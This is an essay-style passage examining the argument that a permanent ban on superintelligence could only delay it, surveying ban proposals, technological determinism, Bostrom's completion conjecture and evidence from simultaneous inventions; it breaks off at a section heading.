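# Would a permanent ban on superintelligence only delay it? The argument from technological inevitability

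## The objection and the bans it is aimed at

Superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. Nobody has built one, but several companies say they intend to, and a growing number of scientists, campaigners and legislators want governments to ban it, in a few cases permanently. A common reply, the inevitability objection, is that a permanent ban cannot work. It holds that superintelligence is possible and would be very valuable to whoever had it, and that someone eventually builds any technology that is both possible and that valuable. On this view, a ban could delay superintelligence and perhaps change who builds it, but could not prevent it.

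Definitions of superintelligence differ, and the scope of a ban depends on which one the law uses. In 2023 OpenAI used the word for systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means, roughly, a machine as capable as a person across all kinds of tasks. US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar began with a much wider definition. Their first summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from early September 2026, covered any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would have included machines well short of superintelligence in the usual sense. By the time they introduced the bill three weeks later, they had narrowed this to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, according to their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation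 to Create New Federal Agency* (2026). They kept a second test that also counts any system capable enough to destroy or disempower humanity, so the ban could cover a fairly narrow machine if it were dangerous enough.

### Who wants to forbid what

People use "ban", "moratorium" and "pause" loosely, so this section sorts the proposals by how each one ends. A pause is a halt that its supporters expect to end fairly soon, either on a set date or once regulators finish a stated task. A conditional prohibition stays until stated conditions hold, however long that takes. A permanent ban has no end date and no condition for lifting it.

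Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, came close to proposing a permanent ban in his Wired essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). He thought computing power might make an intelligent robot possible by 2030, and he worried about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because all three could produce things that copy themselves. He judged defensive shields against such things to be at least as dangerous as the threat, so he proposed "relinquishment", by which he meant that people should limit development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He set no end date and no condition for lifting the limits, though he was offering a principle and not a draft law. His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally, followed by the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. He recognized that this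 model would be hard to apply to the new technologies, because companies were developing them for ordinary markets and inspectors would have to tell forbidden work from legitimate work on a scale nobody had attempted.

The objection is almost as old as the proposal. Ray Kurzweil, the futurist whose forecasts had alarmed Joy, replied the same year. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that the developments were inevitable and that the right response was ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

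The later proposals are mostly pauses and conditional prohibitions. An open letter of March 2023 asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) still quotes it. A draft treaty from later that year, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would have imposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Its principles came partly from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties.

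In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for a prohibition "not lifted before there is" broad scientific consensus that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in (Future of Life Institute, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. The newsletter used the loose heading "moratorium" for the item, while the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave his post a more exact title, *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He also reported the organisers' own polling, in which 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported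 the status quo.

The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is also conditional, although the institute's researchers have warned about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a group of countries in limiting the size of AI training runs and forbidding dangerous research until development can go ahead without catastrophic risk. They concede that the political will for this does not exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would go as far as military force against a state that refused to stop. But on the book's website, under the question *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they write that eighty years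 without superintelligence "might well be enough".

ControlAI, a campaign group that lobbies legislators directly, asks Canada in its *Campaign Statement* to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence. The sentence making this demand includes no time limit or conditions. The group has gained some attention from legislators, but its work has not yet led to a prohibition. Its report for 2025 counted over 110 supportive lawmakers in the United Kingdom, and the post *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* credits it with two debates in the House of Lords and a cross-party amendment in the Commons in March 2026.

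That leaves Sanders and Casar as the clearest advocates of never building superintelligence. When Sanders announced the bill on 3 September 2026, Axios, in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The bill combines two of the three instruments. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI, generally anything trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, until a new federal department had staff and safety rules in place. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), both the Senate and the House versions went to committee and neither has become law. The Los Angeles Times, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), considered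 the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. TechRadar reported that Sanders plans to revive it when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Even the bill's supporters may not all expect the ban to be permanent. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the bill in a personal capacity, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future". A later Congress could also repeal it.

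OpenAI now has its own proposal, which does not fit neatly under any of the three headings. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safeguards improve, and the first would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). This is closer to a conditional prohibition applied in steps than to anything Sanders wants.

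As an objection to banning superintelligence *forever*, the inevitability argument applies to fewer people than its popularity might suggest. A signatory of the 2025 statement can agree that somebody will build superintelligence one day but want the safety problem solved first. The objection still partly applies to such signatories, because a conditional prohibition has to hold until its conditions are met, and nobody knows how long that will take. If the conditions turn out to be unreachable, the prohibition has to hold forever.

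### The argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, the objection looks something like this:

1. Superintelligence is feasible.
2. It is valuable to at least one actor who could build it.
3. Someone eventually builds every technology that is feasible and valuable to such an actor.
4. Therefore someone eventually builds superintelligence, and a permanent ban can only delay it.
5. The delay is not worth its price.
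6. Therefore governments should not ban superintelligence permanently.

Lines 1 to 4 are a forecast. Line 5 is a judgement about whether a ban would do more good than harm, which the forecast alone does not support. Medicine only delays death, but few people think hospitals should close for that reason. An opponent who rejects a ban because it would only delay superintelligence must also show that the years gained are worth less than the harm the ban does through lost benefits, intrusive enforcement, or an advantage for whoever ignores it.

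Someone can also doubt the forecast and still oppose the ban, because they think superintelligence would do a great deal of good. But this is a different argument, and it is strongest if the ban would work, because humanity would then lose the benefits permanently rather than temporarily.

The forecast depends mostly on line 3, which has to be true of a world in which the ban is in force. A long list of inventions that appeared as soon as they became possible is weak support for that line if nobody was trying to stop them. Line 2 is also more open to dispute than it looks. The forecast depends on the value a would-be builder sees, and Yudkowsky and Soares deny that a builder who understood the danger would see any.

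OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, states the forecast briefly. They called stopping superintelligence "unintuitively risky and difficult", since its potential benefits are enormous, building it gets cheaper every year, more and more actors are trying, and it lies on the technological path people are already following. They said stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail. They concluded that "we have to get it right".

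The same post makes stopping look a little less difficult than that passage suggests. It also calls for an international authority with powers to inspect and audit any effort above a certain capability, and suggests a collective agreement to cap the yearly growth of AI capability at the frontier. It says that tracking computing power and energy use could go a long way towards making this practical. An authority that could enforce such a cap would already have much of what it needed to enforce a stop. Three years later Altman and Brockman write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control. This treats not building it as something developers could choose, though it doesn't withdraw the earlier claim about how hard stopping would be, since a company can prefer an outcome without believing it is achievable.

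*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) is the boldest recent statement of the objection. Its authors, who founded Mechanize, a start-up whose business is automating work, hold that "the future course of civilization has already been fixed", at least to a first approximation, by physical constraints and economic incentives. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, and bans on some technologies to barriers that "will only delay the inevitable". Their evidence includes cases in which several inventors independently made the same invention.

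Their essay is about the full automation of human labour, not superintelligence. A machine could do every job without greatly exceeding people at all of them. Still, the reasoning carries over fairly easily, because it is based on competitive advantage. If a country that declines to automate falls behind, one that declined superintelligence would presumably fall further behind, provided that anyone could control the technology.

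Barnett and colleagues also defend a narrower version of line 3 than their metaphor suggests. They accept that governments have held back nuclear power, but attribute this to the availability of coal, gas and other substitutes. They also accept that human cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample", but discount it because cloning would take decades or centuries to bring benefits. They think nobody can forgo a technology that offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages which nothing else provides. This premise is more defensible, but it requires a stronger version of line 2, in which the value of superintelligence is large, fast and irreplaceable, rather than one in which superintelligence is merely valuable to someone.

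In a separate section, they argue against delay. They say full automation is desirable and people should hurry it along, because it would bring material abundance and medical cures that could greatly extend billions of lives. A reader could accept their argument that automation is inevitable and reject this one, or the reverse. They are also open about having a stake in the answer, and they close the essay by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable".

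### Three things "inevitable" can mean

The fatalist claim is that someone will build superintelligence whatever anyone does. Barnett and colleagues come close to this when they write that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies "regardless of what choices we make now". Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with the objection that a ban would only delay superintelligence. If a ban delays it, then choices affect at least the timing, and the timing may determine who builds it and how well they understand it.

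A much weaker claim is that someone will build superintelligence unless the whole world coordinates to prevent it. Most advocates of a ban accept this claim, which is why they want treaties. The Sanders and Casar bill would make it American policy to seek agreements against superintelligence anywhere in the world, according to Bernie Sanders's Senate office. The claim is a strong objection to a ban in one country alone, but it is no objection to a worldwide ban, because it leaves open that worldwide coordination might succeed.

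The objection works against a worldwide permanent ban only if the ban would eventually break down and someone would build superintelligence, even after the world had coordinated for a long time. OpenAI leaned this way in 2023 when it doubted that even global surveillance would be enough, but it called stopping superintelligence "risky and difficult" and did not predict that the effort would fail. The Independent's headline went further, reporting that the company had said superintelligence is "impossible to stop".

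The best support for the endurance claim is probably the falling cost of building superintelligence. As the cost falls, a ban must restrain more and more people, and it fails if even one of them succeeds. Under the question *Why a research ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that if powerful AI ever became trainable on consumer hardware, the measures against it would have to become onerous "and would fail more quickly". That is why they want to outlaw research into better algorithms as well as large training runs. They guess that making it illegal to publish such algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9 percent of people and leave the rest to the police and intelligence agencies, but this guess is little help in predicting what a determined government would do. But costs fall because people spend enormous sums on chips and research, and a ban that worked even moderately well would cut that spending.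 Anyone who projects today's falling costs into a century of prohibition is assuming that the prohibition would change very little. How much the endurance claim threatens a ban also depends on what "in the end" means, since the phrase could describe a ban that fails after ten years or one that fails after a thousand.

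## Technological determinism and the claim that every possible technology gets built

The inevitability objection draws on a much older argument about whether people control the technology they make. Historians and philosophers call one side of that argument technological determinism, a family of views holding that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. This definition combines an effects claim, that machines change how people live, work and govern themselves, with an autonomy claim, that the course of invention depends very little on what anyone wants.

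A person can hold the effects claim without the autonomy claim, as Bernie Sanders seems to. In a video lecture of October 2025, he treated it as agreed that AI would transform the United States and the world. *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026) gives the lecture as an example of determinist thinking. Yet eleven months after the lecture, Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence, which would be pointless if the autonomy claim were true. The objection to a ban depends on the autonomy claim, while the effects claim is, if anything, a reason to want one.

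### Determinists and their critics

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the American economist Heilbroner (1967) made the classic case that inventions come in a fixed order. He held that no society can have the steam-mill without first having the hand-mill, or nuclear power without first having electricity. As evidence, he noted that inventors often arrive at the same thing at the same time, that technology does not leap ahead (nobody tried to extract power from the atom in 1700), and that many scientists were willing to predict, in general terms, what technology would be able to do 25 or even 50 years ahead. He said that this evidence did not amount to proof.

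His explanation was that people cannot build what they do not understand or what their industries cannot make. A working steam engine requires ironworkers who can cast large cylinders accurately, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton had great trouble getting a piston to fit. Hero of Alexandria had described a small steam machine some seventeen centuries earlier, but it was an expensive toy because the metalworking needed to make it a source of power did not exist.

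Even if technologies develop in a fixed order, we can infer little about how fast they develop. Heilbroner applied his sequence only to societies that want to develop and use productive technology, and he accepted that many had not wanted to. Manufacturers in France and then, independently, in England introduced interchangeable parts, but the system did not become established in either country for lack of government interest or market demand. It succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it and labour was expensive. So a society may be unable to skip a step, but it can stay on one for a very long time. Superintelligence also has prerequisites and may well be the next step after today's AI, but that does not force anyone to build it.

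Heilbroner thought determinism was a problem of a particular period of history, in which technical change moves fast while "the agencies for the control or guidance of technology are still rudimentary". It would remain a problem until the public had far more control over technology than it had in 1967. An enforced worldwide ban on superintelligence would be control of about that kind, so his essay is poor support for the view that such a ban must fail.

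Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist, left much less room for choice. In *The Technological Society* (1954), he used "technique" to mean every method that people adopt for its efficiency, in offices and advertising as much as in engineering. He argued that once somebody finds the most efficient method, people in practice no longer have a choice, and that each technique creates problems that only more technique can solve. Technique therefore grows without anyone directing it. But in his foreword to the American edition, Ellul made this forecast conditional on people abandoning their responsibility for values and not even considering resistance.

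In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner treated loss of control mainly as a political failure. He argued that people build large technical systems without asking what those systems will require of them, then change their goals to suit the systems, a process he called reverse adaptation. This explains why a society might build superintelligence without ever deciding to, but a society that is debating a ban has at least begun to consider the decision.

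Sociologists then attacked the claim that technology is autonomous. In 1984 Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker used the history of the bicycle to argue that groups of users and makers determine what a technology becomes. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled bicycle because it was fast and dangerous, while many women and older riders considered it unsafe. The air-filled tyre was introduced to reduce vibration, and racing cyclists laughed at it until riders who used it started winning. On this account, invention can take many directions, and its direction and speed depend on what these groups want.

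Pinch and Bijker's history of the bicycle gives supporters of a ban only limited help. The Victorians chose among many designs of bicycle, but they did not choose to go without bicycles. Someone who believes that superintelligence is inevitable can accept all of this history and say that people will likewise choose among several kinds of superintelligence.

*Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith and Marx, 1994) collects thirteen essays from both sides, including Heilbroner's article. In one, Bruce Bimber distinguished three views often called determinism: that the laws of nature fix the course of technology whatever people want, that people have come to value efficiency above everything else, and that technologies have unintended consequences. He thought only the first should be called determinism. In another, Thomas Hughes argued that large technical systems gain momentum. People can steer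 a young system fairly easily, but this becomes hard once the system has a lot of capital and many trained staff and organizations with a stake in it. If Hughes is right, a ban is easier to impose before the AI industry has grown much further.

Most scholars of technology now favour some version of the social view, but it has not spread far outside their field. Winner observed in a later essay, cited in Technology and Society, that nearly everyone else still thinks people "must scramble to catch up" with developments beyond their judgement.

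### How the answer changes with scale

In 2015 Allan Dafoe, a political scientist now at Google DeepMind, complained that scholars mostly used "technological determinism" to dismiss each other's work, and he proposed treating it as a matter of degree. In his typology, a claim is more determinist the more autonomy or power to shape society it attributes to technology. He also argued that determinists and constructivists can both be right, because they tend to look at different scales. A historian who studies one workshop over ten years will find arguments, accidents and decisions that could have gone the other way, while one who compares continents over thousands of years will find that farming, cities and writing appeared in places that had no contact with one another.

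He attributes the large-scale pattern to competition. In a podcast interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he cited an old saying that technology merely opens a door, and added that "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

Dafoe's account gives determinism the most weight at the largest scales of space and time, which supports the objection, since a permanent worldwide ban is a choice at that scale. But the long-run pattern comes from a world of many separate societies, in which one society's refusal did not bind the others. It is also a pattern in broad kinds of technology. Weapons became steadily more destructive over ten thousand years, and that trend would look much the same if one feasible weapon were missing. An opponent of the ban could reply that superintelligence is not like a single missing weapon, because it continues a broad trend of machines taking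 over mental work. That may be right, but it depends on how superintelligence is classified, which the historical record doesn't settle.

For the objection to hold, even a lasting worldwide ban would have to fail, and few of these writers went that far. Ellul came close, and Barnett and colleagues come closer still. The most precise version is a conjecture by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

### The technological completion conjecture

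In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) conjectures that as long as scientific and technological work does not "effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities" that any possible technology could provide. He presents this as a bolder version of the idea that humanity will obtain most such capabilities in the long run.

Heilbroner thought that inventions come in a fixed order but that their arrival is not guaranteed. Bostrom, by contrast, leaves the order open but expects all the important capabilities to arrive eventually if research continues, though he allows that in a rerun of history the Industrial Revolution might never have happened. He compares research to pouring sand into a large box. The pourer decides where the piles grow first, but the whole box fills if the pouring goes on for long enough.

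People often shorten the conjecture, but its exact wording matters. The summary in the EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* omits "effectively" and "important basic", which makes the claim considerably stronger. Without "effectively", a single researcher who kept working would satisfy the condition.

On Bostrom's reading, the conjecture's condition would still hold under a ban on superintelligence. He writes about whether "our general techno-scientific enterprise continues", and the ban would leave chemistry, medicine and most of computing running. The conjecture would therefore still predict superintelligence. A supporter of the ban might reply that the condition would be false because efforts to develop superintelligence would cease, but this works only if the condition is about each technology separately.

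It does so only by assuming that no such ban lasts. Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to develop even with endless effort. Or people might never develop the only technology that provides it, even though they could have and other research continued. A successful permanent ban would be an example of the second. Anyone who cites the conjecture against the ban is therefore assuming the point in dispute, because the conjecture is a general claim that nothing like a successful ban will ever happen.

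Obtaining a capability is also different from building a machine. Bostrom counts technology as information, so the technology is the knowledge of how to make tractors, while a farmer's tractor is an artefact. He adds that people who obtain a capability may not use it. Humanity could perhaps fulfil the conjecture by learning how to build superintelligence and then never building it. In practice this would be precarious, since anyone with the knowledge and enough chips could build it.

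Bostrom repeats the conjecture in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he discusses the complaint that blocking research is futile because somebody else will do it. He observes that scientists rarely make this complaint when a government offers to increase their funding. He also thinks policy matters even if the conjecture is true, because policy can affect when a technology arrives and who has it first.

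### Progress in neighbouring fields

Bostrom does give an argument for the conjecture, and it offers the best way to repair the objection. He suggests two ways humanity could reach a capability that nobody had made a priority. Researchers might find an indirect route to it through some other technology, or general progress in instruments and understanding might make the direct route so easy that "even a tiny effort will succeed".

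Both could happen with superintelligence. Under a ban, engineers would still make faster chips for games and weather forecasts, neuroscientists would still study how brains learn, and companies would still improve narrow programs for designing drugs. Hardware made for other purposes has advanced AI before. In 2012 researchers in Toronto trained the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom on two graphics cards that Nvidia sold for video games, though most of the progress since then has required money spent directly on AI.

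Bostrom, however, is describing a neglected field, where nobody tries to stop a tiny effort. Under a ban, the same effort must also evade inspectors and the police, so it could fail even if the technology were easy to build.

Let *N* be the smallest effort, in money, chips, skilled people and time, that could produce superintelligence in a given year. Let *H* be the largest effort anyone could complete despite enforcement of the ban. The ban can hold as long as *N* is greater than *H*. According to the repaired argument, *N* will eventually fall below *H*, and somebody will then build superintelligence.

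General progress probably does lower *N*, perhaps by a lot. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so nothing in physics seems to require a data centre for human-level thought, though a superintelligence might need more. But general progress can also lower *H*. In a shorter essay also called *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom expects better surveillance and data-mining to let people track events in the physical world to an unprecedented extent. The conjecture gives no reason to think that *N* will fall faster than *H*. It even suggests that *N* must eventually stop falling, since Bostrom's box is finite and research in the neighbouring fields would one day be complete. If *N* stopped above *H*, the ban could last indefinitely.

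The objector can fairly reply that *N* needs to fall below *H* only once, while the enforcers have to prevent this every year. The enforcers could extend the ban to more neighbouring fields, as Yudkowsky and Soares already want to do with research into algorithms. Each extension would sacrifice more medical advances and more freedom. A ban on nearly all research would make Bostrom's condition false in the sense he intended, but very few people would want to live under it.

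Bostrom does describe a world in which development stops like this. A very stable political system, with much greater powers of surveillance and control over its population, might decide to preserve the status quo. He thinks any such plateau becomes less likely the longer the period considered, but that this kind is more likely to last than a cycle of repeated collapse and recovery. The shorter essay explains part of the reason. In the past, when one country adopted policies that stopped growth, others continued to develop until they could invade it or force it to reform. A singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with only one independent agent at the top, would have no outside competitor to do this. The treaties that most supporters of a ban have in mind would not create a singleton. They would leave rival states in place, each with its own army and economy, and each with a reason to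 worry about what the others were doing in secret.

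## What simultaneous inventions show about inevitability

Bostrom's conjecture covers the whole future of technology, so nobody can check it directly. People who want evidence for it usually turn to multiple discovery, in which two or more people independently make the same discovery or invention at about the same time. If several people were about to invent the telephone, stopping one would have made little difference.

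In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the best-known list of simultaneous inventions, with 148 cases. According to Kelly (2010), they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for parallel inventions between 1420 and 1901. They found at least six men who claimed to have independently applied electricity to the railway, and asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place, and do not depend on any single inventor. Some of their cases were only loosely simultaneous. Five men claimed the steamboat, but the Marquis de Jouffroy tested his in 1783 and Robert Fulton began his passenger service in 1807.

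The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, proposing that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples" and that those made only once are the ones that need explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts his example of Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until other people made them again. Lists of multiples probably leave out many cases, because a scientist who reads that somebody else has solved a problem usually stops working on it.

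Barnett and colleagues quote Merton to support their claim that people discover technologies in a sequence they did not choose. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both worked out the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain reportedly first ran their jet engines a month apart in 1937. Barnett and colleagues also estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

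The argument for inevitability generalizes from cases like Hall's. If he had died in 1885, Héroult would still have found the process in 1886. If the same is true of most inventions, individuals hardly matter, and what people invent must depend on existing knowledge and the demand for new things. On this view, somebody will make an invention once the knowledge and demand for it exist.

Simultaneous invention is a good argument against the idea that inventions depend on rare geniuses. It is a weaker argument against a ban, because governments can change how many people work on a problem. Merton (1963) included this condition in his own statement of the idea in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, writing that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools accumulate and when "an appreciable number of investigators" turn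 their attention to the problem. A ban on superintelligence would leave much of the knowledge in place, but it would aim to keep the number of investigators very small.

### The discoveries nobody made

A list of simultaneous inventions includes only things that somebody invented, so it cannot show how many inventions were possible in 1850 that nobody has thought of since.

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested that chance might explain simultaneous discoveries. Suppose a thousand discoveries are within reach, and researchers make a thousand finds among them, randomly and independently. They will make some discoveries more than once and miss others. The Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counting independent events, gives the proportions. If researchers make each discovery *m* times on average, the share they make exactly *k* times is *mᵏe⁻ᵐ/k!*, and the share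 they never make is *e⁻ᵐ*. In this example *m* is 1, so they miss about 37 percent of the discoveries, make another 37 percent once, and make 26 percent twice or more.

A historian in that world would see only the discoveries that people had made, and would find that about 42 percent of them were multiples. This would look like strong evidence that discoveries are inevitable, even though people had missed more than a third of the possible discoveries.

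The psychologist Simonton describes two tests of Price's suggestion in *Abstracts 1-199*, a catalogue of his own papers. In 1978 he found that the Poisson distribution could predict almost all the variation in how many discoveries had two discoverers, how many had three, and so on, in the lists compiled by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas. He concluded that discoveries are not probable enough to avoid "a large proportion of total failures". A year later he used 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors to compare three explanations: genius, chance, and the zeitgeist, meaning that the conditions of a period make a discovery ripe. Chance explained the data best and the zeitgeist came second, so ripeness does seem to matter.

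The 37 percent figure is an illustration, not a measured value. The lists contain no missed discoveries, so Simonton had to infer their number from the rest of the distribution. Simulations with different assumptions can produce the same pattern of multiples but different numbers of missed discoveries. Price and Simonton showed that a long list of multiples is compatible with many missed discoveries, but not that any particular discovery is easy to miss.

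An average of 1 could also conceal big differences. If half of all possible discoveries had an average of 1.9 and the other half 0.1, people would miss about 15 percent of the first half and 90 percent of the second. Superintelligence, if it is feasible, presumably has a high average, because several companies are already trying to build it. The formula gives these results for a few averages:

| Average number of times (*m*) | Never | Once | Twice or more |
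|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 3% | 96% |

Suppose, for illustration, that without a ban an average of five groups would independently build superintelligence within a century. The chance that none would is below 1 percent. If a ban cut that average by 99 percent, to 0.05, the chance that none would build it would rise to about 95 percent.

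An opponent of the ban can use the same formula. The average increases with time, so after a hundred such centuries it would be back to 5. In this model, a ban that cuts the chances to a hundredth makes the expected wait a hundred times longer, but still finite. The ban would then only delay superintelligence, as the opponent says, though the delay could be longer than recorded history. The ban could do more than delay superintelligence if every attempt that escaped it fell short of *N*, the smallest effort that could succeed, because the average would then be zero however long the ban lasted.

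### How often researchers duplicate each other

Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to count duplication across whole fields, whereas Ogburn and Thomas collected only striking cases. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said somebody had already beaten them to their current project. The average project was perhaps half finished, so Clancy doubles this to about 2.5 percent per project. Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, deposit almost all their results in a shared database before publication, which makes duplication unusually easy to see. In 2.9 percent of cases, two or more teams had independently worked on the same protein or a closely related one. Formal disputes over who invented something first affected only about 0.02 percent of American patents.

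Clancy then asks what would happen if the first discoverer gave up. If somebody else has an estimated 2 to 3 percent chance of making the discovery each year, the chance that nobody makes it within twenty years is between 54 and 67 percent.

But the rate is much higher for work that people expect to be important. Structural biologists can guess which proteins will interest their colleagues, and the most popular group of proteins attracted almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy suggests that an important discovery might have a 10 percent chance of being made each year, so the chance that everyone misses it for twenty years falls to 12 percent. He thinks the core of human knowledge is fairly secure against the loss of any one researcher, but the more peripheral parts are not.

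This finding helps the objector more than the famous pairs of inventors do. Discoveries are most likely to be missed when their importance becomes clear only afterwards, and the importance of superintelligence is already clear. But important proteins are hard to miss because they attract so many biologists, who can expect a good publication and don't risk prison. The number of people who would try to build superintelligence under a ban depends on how its appeal compares with the penalties, and Clancy's figures come from fields where research isn't penalized.

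### Societies that developed apart

Hall and Héroult worked on different continents but drew on the same published chemistry, so their case doesn't show whether a civilization with a different history would have found the same process. For an example of separate development, Barnett and colleagues cite the Aztecs, whose ancestors had been out of contact with the Old World for over 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519. Like the Spanish, the Aztecs had irrigated farms, cities on rectangular grids, currency, tax officials and a professional army. Barnett and colleagues infer from these similarities that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

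In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI start-up Workshop Labs, responds with the example of the wheel. He points out that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but did not build carts, even though the Maya had paved roads, one of them over sixty miles long. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable animals to pull a cart. Drago replies that people could have pushed carts or wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs.

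The llamas are weak evidence, because they lived in the Andes and the wheeled toys come from Mesoamerica, thousands of kilometres away. No society is known to have had both. The wheelbarrow is a better example, and it applies outside the Americas too. Europeans used carts for thousands of years before wheelbarrows became common there in the Middle Ages. A society can evidently have all the parts of a useful machine and go without it for a very long time.

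Science also diverged during more recent separations. Clancy describes how the First World War split scientists into two camps, with journals from enemy countries arriving more than a year late. The subjects the two sides wrote about grew less alike each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for twenty years and asked everyone in the United States who might know the answer. It turned out that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. Clancy is careful not to read too much into this, because American mathematics as a whole does not seem to have changed dramatically once the Soviet work arrived. The most important ideas may have already crossed the border, or both sides may have found them.

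The Aztecs and the Spanish did have broad similarities, which fit the large-scale pattern that Dafoe attributes to competition. Drago's account of the exceptions is compatible with this. He says many societies in Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed a state because they lacked the competition that produced states elsewhere.

### Long waits and changes of order

Barnett and colleagues also claim that technologies "routinely emerge soon after they become possible". This is easier to test than a claim about what happens eventually, and the record is mixed. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious, well-resourced attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. Demand was high, since bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year in 1930.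 People had noticed the effect of moulds on infection many times over thousands of years before Fleming, and had done even less about it. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people commonly think.

Part of the delay had a technical cause, because penicillin was unstable and chemists who tried to purify it in the early 1930s gave up. Eleven years is also short compared with a permanent ban, though other inventions took longer. (Roughly) Daily (2025) quotes the writer Brian Potter on how common multiple invention is, but he also thinks long delays may be common. In another quoted passage, he says the scientific and technical ingredients of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them. Yet Nikolay Basov and Alexander Prokhorov developed the idea independently in the Soviet Union at about the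 same time. Two groups can arrive together at something that others could have built a generation earlier, probably because new interests have drawn them to the same problem.

Drago's most extreme example is the geared astronomical calculator that Greek craftsmen built in the second century BC. Nobody is known to have made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. An objector can answer that clockwork eventually returned, but Drago complains that a claim of inevitability with no deadline is unfalsifiable. A supporter of the ban would still count a delay of some fifteen centuries as a success.

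Even if every technology arrives in the end, people may be able to choose which of two arrives first. Differential technological development means deliberately speeding up safer or protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Drago's main example is renewable energy, where governments subsidised wind and solar power until both could compete with coal. He also gives the AI industry as an example. OpenAI began as a non-profit with wealthy donors who did not expect a return, and Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when keeping it secret might have been more profitable. Drago thinks these choices brought advanced AI decades closer.

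The subsidies changed the order in which cheap energy sources arrived, but people still know how to burn coal. Renewable energy is therefore a better precedent for a conditional prohibition, which would hold superintelligence back while researchers worked on safety, than for a permanent ban. Drago wants to develop narrow systems and tools that assist people as competitive alternatives to full automation. His company builds some of them, so he has a commercial interest in this argument, as Barnett and colleagues do in theirs.

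### Replacing one inventor and replacing everyone

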